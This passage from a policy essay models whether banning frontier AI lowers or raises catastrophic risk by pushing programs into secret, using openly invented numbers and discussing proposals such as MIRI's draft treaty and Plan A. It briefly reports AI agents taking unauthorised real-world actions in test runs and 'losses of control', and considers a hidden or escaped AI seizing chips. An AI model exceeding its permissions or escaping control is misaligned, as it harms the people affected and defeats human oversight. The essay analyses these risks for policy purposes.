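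Most of these remedies could work in secret, as naval inspection does, but it would be hard to protect people who object. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept officials in existing agencies from using similar channels for objecting. That fear would be greater in a covert program, because leaders may see an unhappy engineer as the person most likely to expose them. Legal protection would also do little for staff, because they couldn't tell a court where they work.

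### Why there is no accident rate

The accident rate of covert AI programs can't be calculated because nobody knows how many accidents they have or how much activity they carry out. Even for open developers, the published counts measure different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| more than 80 | losses of control during testing that OpenAI admitted, according to California |
| 27 | such incidents that OpenAI had publicly reported by 16 November 2026 |
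| 59 | public incidents at all companies, July 2025 to September 2026, in the review IT Brew describes |
| 30 | incidents since 2022 in the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database |
| 10 of 122 | test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world |

The Vienna figure comes from ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. Although it covers a longer period than the 59, it is about half as large, so the two lists must define an incident differently. Only the British figure has a denominator. Ten runs out of 122 is 8 percent, with a range of about 4 to 15 percent from chance alone. But Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the 8 percent as a failure rate for AI products, because the testers allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The testers found no resulting harm.

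A lack of reported accidents at a hidden program would be weak evidence that accidents were rare. If a defector reported that a program had run for two years without an accident, that would rule out only an average of more than 1.5 accidents a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The defector may also not have heard of accidents at other sites.

An assessor can instead estimate the ratio of the harm expected from the hidden program to the harm expected if the same state worked openly at the same level of capability. For failures that people can stop, this ratio is roughly the product of how often failures start, how long they last and how much harm they do per day, each relative to the open program. The values below are invented, with the open program set at 1.

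| Hidden program | Failures started | Time until stopped | Harm per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict isolation, independent inspectors | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strict isolation, staff afraid to report | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary isolation, staff afraid to report, outside help refused | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The three cases differ sixteenfold, and nothing in the public record would justify a much narrower range. The ratio seems more likely to be above 1 than below it. In the Soviet accidents, leaders delayed help to protect a secret, while the US Navy achieved its safety record in a program that had outside reviewers and did not have to deny its existence. But confidence in that judgment should be low, because it rests on a few cases from other technologies.

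The product also stops being useful if a single escaped model could do permanent harm, because even a quick response would come too late. The assessor should then look mainly at how likely the first failure is. A hidden program's isolation would tend to lower that likelihood, but its lack of outside review would tend to raise it.

An estimate of how secrecy affects accident risk should depend more on evidence about the particular state than on general arguments. The most useful facts about its other secret programs are whether inspectors report to someone outside the project, whether staff know what they are working on, and whether a junior engineer has ever stopped a test without being fired.

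## Whether driving programs underground lowers the total risk

A ban can slow hidden programs and still raise the total risk if those programs are careless enough or if too few programs stop. An assessor therefore has to consider together how much hiding delays a program, how dangerous hidden work is, and what fraction of programs hide instead of stopping (the displacement share).

### A model with three terms

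The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

total risk = share of programs that continue × chance that they reach dangerous capability in the period × chance of catastrophe if they do

Dangerous capability here means AI that could cause a worldwide catastrophe. Take an invented example. Without a ban, every program continues in the open, has a 90 percent chance of reaching dangerous capability, and then has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is 9 percent. Now suppose enforcement stops 80 percent of programs and the rest hide. If the hidden ones have a 25 percent chance of reaching dangerous capability and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe when they do, the total is

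0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2 percent

The ban divides the risk by 5 by stopping some programs and by another 3.6 by slowing the rest. Each hidden program that succeeds is four times as dangerous as an open one, so the ban reduces the total risk by a factor of 4.5.

Driving programs underground can also raise the total risk. If every program hides and half of them reach dangerous capability, the total risk is half the chance that a hidden program with that capability causes a catastrophe. Hiding is then worse than open work once that chance exceeds 18 percent.

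The next table gives the displacement share above which the ban does more harm than good, again using an open risk of 9 percent as the baseline. If the invented accident ratios for hidden programs also applied to catastrophes, the chance of catastrophe would be 5, 20 or 80 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe, hidden program | 25% reach dangerous capability | 50% do | 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ban always helps | ban always helps | ban always helps |
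| 20% | ban always helps | 90% | 50% |
| 40% | 90% | 45% | 25% |
| 80% | 45% | 23% | 13% |

People disagree most about the absolute chance of catastrophe, and the comparison doesn't need it. A ban lowers the risk whenever

displacement share × (hidden ÷ open chance of reaching dangerous capability) × (hidden ÷ open chance of catastrophe) < 1

In the example this product is 0.22. Two people who put the chance of AI going wrong at 10 percent and 1 percent can agree about a ban if they agree on how much secrecy multiplies that chance. Someone who thinks open development almost certainly ends in catastrophe has to put the last ratio near 1, because a chance can't exceed 100 percent, so for that person a ban helps whenever it stops or slows anyone.

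One easy way to misuse the model is to count programs without weighting them by their chance of reaching dangerous capability. Suppose a ban stops eight small companies while two states with plenty of chips and experts continue in secret. The displacement share is 20 percent by number, but if those two states had nearly all the chance of reaching dangerous capability, the weighted share is close to 100 percent. That outcome is quite likely, because the states best able to hide a program are also the hardest to punish.

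The other is to leave the period vague. The program in the running case needs 5.5 years to match the starting frontier if its algorithms improve as fast as those developed openly, and 10.9 years if they improve half as fast. Neither version would finish within five years, and both could within fifteen. A slower program also gives outsiders longer to find it. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding it each year and discovery ends the program, the faster version has a 75 percent chance of finishing and the slower one 57 percent. If the annual chance of discovery is 15 percent, the chances of finishing fall to 41 and 17 percent.

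The result is an average per program. If ten independent open programs each had a 9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 61 percent, compared with 18 percent if each had a 2 percent chance. The examples below cover a single program, so the displacement share is the chance that it continues in secret instead of stopping.

### Leakage too small to matter

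Researchers at MIRI expect some cheating under their draft agreement but think it would be too small to matter. They believe inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. One of them guesses that inspectors would miss the equivalent of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 chips, and adds that this stock would shrink as chips broke.

Inspectors would also watch people. The same researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. That would lengthen the wait in the running example from 5.5 years to 16.

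This rests on the view that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would pay for better inspections when the existing ones fell short, accept more intrusive inspections at home, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a state that couldn't prove its compliance. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". In the model, the threat lowers the displacement share and the inspections lower the chance of success.

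The agreement's weak point is research. The upper end of the guess about missed chips equals the running case, but having far fewer chips would not delay a covert program by much. At the open algorithmic pace, a single site with 10,000 H100e would need 8.4 years, only about three more than the running case with fifty times as many chips. Whether the leakage is tolerable therefore depends mainly on whether the agreement slows algorithmic progress, and MIRI cites early evidence that chip controls alone would not slow it. About two thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The 500 researchers are also the people a covert program would most want to recruit.

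MIRI answers that many innovations still need a large test before anyone can rely on them. Its draft allows only approved techniques in reported runs, so a hidden team couldn't do such a test on monitored chips. That would hamper a team with few chips of its own much more than the team in the running case.

A halt might also leave governments with no idea what a hidden program could achieve, and their uncertainty would grow over the decades. One remedy is a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a covert program might have. The researcher at MIRI is undecided about this, sometimes seeing it as ordinary security testing and sometimes as a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". With the invented numbers, a shadow project that had a 25 percent chance of reaching dangerous capability, and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it did,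 would add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, more than the 2 points from the program it was imitating. It would make sense only if its supervisors could reliably stop it short of the dangerous level.

### A slow rival as a deadline

The AI Futures Project also expects hidden programs to be slow, but concludes that lawful developers have only a limited time before one could catch up. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander expects catching up to take more than a decade and argues that the lawful developers should get what they want from the agreement before then.

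He ranks a hidden program second among the risks of going slowly, behind the collapse of the agreement itself. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons together lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Another risk is that chips and algorithms improve until hardware on the scale of a university's can train dangerous AI, after which no state could check on another. The plan therefore has the United States and China raise a shared limit on capability as fast as they safely can, until a pause in the mid-2030s. Until then, a hidden program has to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing.

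A deadline is useful only if governments know roughly when it falls. *Additional research for Plan A* says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. It also warns that such projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has begun to speed up AI research. A government that can't tell whether it has six years or fifteen may plan for six and cut short the safety work the agreement was meant to allow.

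The lawful project is dangerous too. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan. The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win, as quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. With the invented 40 percent chance of catastrophe, an attempt would add less than 4 percentage points. On these figures, most of the remaining danger comes from sources other than the hidden program, which is a reason not to let that program determine how fast the lawful project moves.

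The scenario concludes from the same odds that a covert project wouldn't be worth attempting. The reader disagreed, arguing that if China signed and cheated, it would gain from the United States slowing down even if its covert project failed. A state's decision to cheat may therefore depend more on what it risks if others find out than on its chance of winning. An assessor shouldn't assume that a low chance of success will deter most states from trying.

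### Threats and the loss of warning

Some analysts worry that a ban deprives governments of the visibility they need to see danger coming. Anyone who declares forbidden work admits to breaking the ban. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a weaker agreement in which the United States and China could both continue training, but would declare every run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Each would know roughly what the other was building, and would have less reason to hide work that it could lawfully do in the open.

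Visibility also makes it easier to find problems nobody has thought of, and outsiders can't examine a program they don't know exists. A METR employee writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes assessing AI companies by questionnaire. METR had to show in advance why each question was relevant to risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. If all research were open, outsiders could follow up on anything that looked odd, discuss it with anyone, and see immediately when a company broke a rule.

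But if every program continues in the open and 90 percent reach dangerous capability, openness would have to cut the chance that such a program causes a catastrophe from 10 percent to 2.2 percent to match the ban's total risk of 2 percent. Better information would be unlikely to achieve that unless governments were also willing to stop the programs they saw.

States may not agree even to give warning. Daley expects the bargain to appeal to both sides only if neither thinks a small lead would last. If a lead in AI turned out to be decisive, the leader would lose by revealing it and would have no reason to take part. Planned Obsolescence makes a similar point about full openness, under which American companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China.

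Inspections also reveal secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, and both countries continued them.

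Daley's example also suggests a way to keep some of the warning, which is to prohibit large training runs only if a state fails to declare them. A state could then continue its program without penalty by declaring it, whereas an outright ban would require it to stop.

### Cheating against a frozen frontier

Once an agreement halts frontier AI development, any progress past the limit puts the cheater in the lead. A member of the AI Futures Project made this objection to a proposal to dismantle the chip industry. In that scenario, negotiations on restarting AI development are still under way in 2040, while a covert project with 100,000 chips is a few years from automating AI research. The same project would give its owner little advantage if lawful developers had kept adding chips.

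A supporter of dismantling replied that the owner of a better model would still need robots, factories and drones to win, and that others would notice a state building them in a world that had few. Under the AI 2040 plan, by contrast, a hidden AI could take over a small part of a huge stock of lawful chips and connect to an existing robot economy. He also thought espionage was more than 70 percent likely to uncover a covert project, and that governments serious enough to have blown up their own chip machines would probably bomb it. Whether a freeze is more or less risky therefore depends on whether a hidden program can win by intelligence alone or needs many chips and machines.

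The supporter thought neither government would want to cheat, because both would be afraid of AI. Another commenter answered that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain power over the other by going slightly past it. States sometimes keep promises that don't serve them, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the ban, which is a reason not to rely on this.

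The temptation to cheat would be greatest after a breakthrough. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant asked what would happen if both governments learned of an algorithm so efficient that either could secretly run many superintelligent AIs. The agreement would survive only if each government refused to do so while knowing that the other could. Refusing would require much more fear of AI than signing the agreement did.

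The three-term model leaves out strategic advantage, because it counts a hidden program that succeeds without an accident as harmless. Other countries may not see it that way, since they would have had no chance to prepare. In the invented example, the chance of such a success is

0.2 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 3 percent

Even if all these successes ended with one state dominating the rest, and that counted as a catastrophe, the total would be 5 percent. That is still below the 9 percent for open development, which could also end in domination. The conclusion changes if more programs hide, because with a displacement share of 90 percent, catastrophes and secret successes together come to 22.5 percent.

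### False alarms

Enforcement can also do harm when nobody has cheated. An error of a quarter of a percent in the world's chip count would equal all the chips in the running case. As *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out, someone has to decide whether such an anomaly is an accounting mistake or a sign of a covert project.

Because most states would comply, most accusations could be wrong. Suppose inspectors monitor 100 states, one of which has a hidden program. If they have a 90 percent chance of flagging the cheater and a 5 percent chance of flagging each honest state, they can expect 0.9 correct accusations and about five false ones, so only about 15 percent of accusations would be right.

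False accusations are tolerable if they lead to a visit, but much less so if they lead to an air strike. Suppose each one had a 1 percent chance of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. Five of them would add about 5 percentage points to the total risk, which would cancel most of the ban's advantage over open development. If the chance were 1.4 percent each, they would cancel all of it.

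These numbers are invented, but they show why the procedure after an alarm matters as much as the sensitivity of the detectors. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that its plan has no decision procedures, although it describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing. One of the plan's authors replied for the project that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The author thought that countries handling disputes case by case, with full transparency, would still do better than they do today, and invited better ideas. That may be true of ordinary disputes, but improvising seems dangerous when the accusation is secret superintelligence work and both sides may think they have only weeks to act.

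More monitoring doesn't necessarily reduce tensions either. Daley argues that better analysis of monitoring data improves detection but also lets inspectors infer secrets they weren't meant to learn. If a government withholds data to protect those secrets, some uncertainty remains, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can cite that uncertainty to demand even more access.

### If the agreement collapses

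A ban that lasts only a few years may postpone the danger and make it worse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Borrowing that figure for the invented example gives

total risk = 0.52 × 2 percent + 0.48 × risk after a collapse

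The ban still keeps the total risk below the original 9 percent as long as the risk after a collapse is below about 17 percent. The risk after a collapse depends on what states built up before it.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan would let far too much computing power build up. The plan pauses most software progress around 2030 but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the plan collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be roughly 600 times as fast, and the same progress could take less than a day.

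Plan A aims to make chips produced after the agreement unusable if the agreement ends. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that the rival country controls. Zvi calls this mutually assured compute destruction in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

Destroying the lawful chips would remove the computing power needed for a sudden race, but it would also remove the lawful developers' lead over anyone who had cheated. Those developers start with 200 times the computing power of the covert program in the running case, but after mutual destruction the hidden chips might be among the best still working. More reliable kill switches would destroy more of the lawful chips, so using them would give anyone with a hidden stock a larger advantage.

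*Additional research for Plan A* mentions keeping the total number of chips low as a possible answer to Forethought. That would leave less to destroy, but a hidden stock of a given size would matter more from the start.

### What the delay is for

The invented total of 2 percent covers only the period of the ban. If lawful developers restart afterwards and their work is exactly as dangerous as before, the risk over both periods is

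1 − (0.98 × 0.91) = 10.8 percent

which is more than the 9 percent without any ban. The delay would have added the risk from the hidden program and removed nothing. If researchers used the time to halve the chance of catastrophe from lawful work, the combined risk would be 6.4 percent. The break-even point is a fall from 10 percent to about 8, so the safety research would not have to be especially successful.

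The AI Futures Project hopes for much more than that. As Alexander describes its plan in *Introducing Plan A*, developers would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep it in guarded data centers, and put billions of copies to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. MIRI's draft would instead halt development until someone can show it is safe to continue, which would give human researchers more time but less capable AI assistants.

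Alexander notes that delaying advanced AI also leaves the world without its help against nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer. He thinks this is a reason to delay for decades rather than centuries. A hidden program shortens the acceptable delay, because its chance of success grows every year that lawful developers wait.

### How policies change each term

A government has options between a ban backed by force and no limits at all. It can combine the policies below, each of which affects the terms of the model differently.

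| Policy | Share that hides | Chance of reaching dangerous capability | Chance of catastrophe if reached | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of force | falls if states believe the threat | falls if discovery is likely | may rise, since admitting an accident invites attack | war after a false alarm |
| Inspections | falls | falls, especially for slow programs | little direct effect | exposure of secrets |
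| Protected reporting | falls somewhat | falls as leaks become likelier | falls if staff can report hazards, rises if leaders isolate them | false reports |
| Higher thresholds | falls | rises for lawful programs | falls if more work stays visible | smaller safety margin |
| Declaration amnesty | falls | falls as programs give up chips | little direct effect | states may wait for the next amnesty |

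Threats work poorly alone, because a state that expects an attack if anyone discovers its program has reason to hide accidents instead of asking for help. Without inspections, the threat also depends on intelligence that may be wrong. Inspections help most against slow programs. In the slower version of the running case, raising the yearly chance of discovery from 5 to 15 percent cut the chance of finishing by 70 percent.

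Engineers could reduce what inspections give away by building chips that prove how they have been used without revealing the training method. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends building a data center that outsiders can fully verify, to show that such checks work. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing without another country's cooperation. These methods would expose none of the monitoring country's secrets and would still work after an agreement collapsed.

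Protected reporting takes few resources by comparison, and IFP wants Congress to pass laws on whistleblower protection and incident reporting for AI companies. Those laws would make open developers safer but would affect a hidden foreign program only through offers such as asylum and rewards. Leaders who feared defectors might respond by telling staff even less. If reporting cut a hidden program's chance of success by a quarter, but the leaders' response raised the chance that success would lead to catastrophe from 40 to 53 percent, the total risk would stay about the same.

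A higher threshold gives fewer developers a reason to hide. Suppose raising it reduced the displacement share from 20 to 5 percent, so the risk from hidden work fell from 2 percent to 0.5. The other 95 percent would continue lawfully below the threshold, each with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it reached dangerous capability. The higher threshold would lower total risk as long as lawful programs had less than a 16 percent chance of reaching that capability. That chance rises every year that algorithms improve, so a threshold that was safe when governments set it would have to come down later.

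IFP proposes a conditional version of the threshold. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. Governments would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. They would push a developer to move chips and staff to safety work, or to spreading existing AI more widely, only once it had crossed one of those thresholds. IFP also wants any measure to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. That matters for the displacement share because honest states have a reason to start cheating if they alone obey a rule and it puts them at a serious disadvantage.

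An amnesty could give states that hid chips before the agreement, or that regret hiding them, a limited time to declare them without punishment, as long as inspectors could monitor the chips from then on. If that persuaded half of the hidden programs to come forward, the risk would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. States would be more willing to declare their chips if the chips kept their value. MIRI's draft would let owners keep using monitored chips to run existing models. MIRI expects this to support a strong legal market, which would also leave fewer cheap chips for smugglers and criminals. But the amnesty has to be hard to repeat, because a state that expects a second one can keep its program running and declare it only when inspectors get close.
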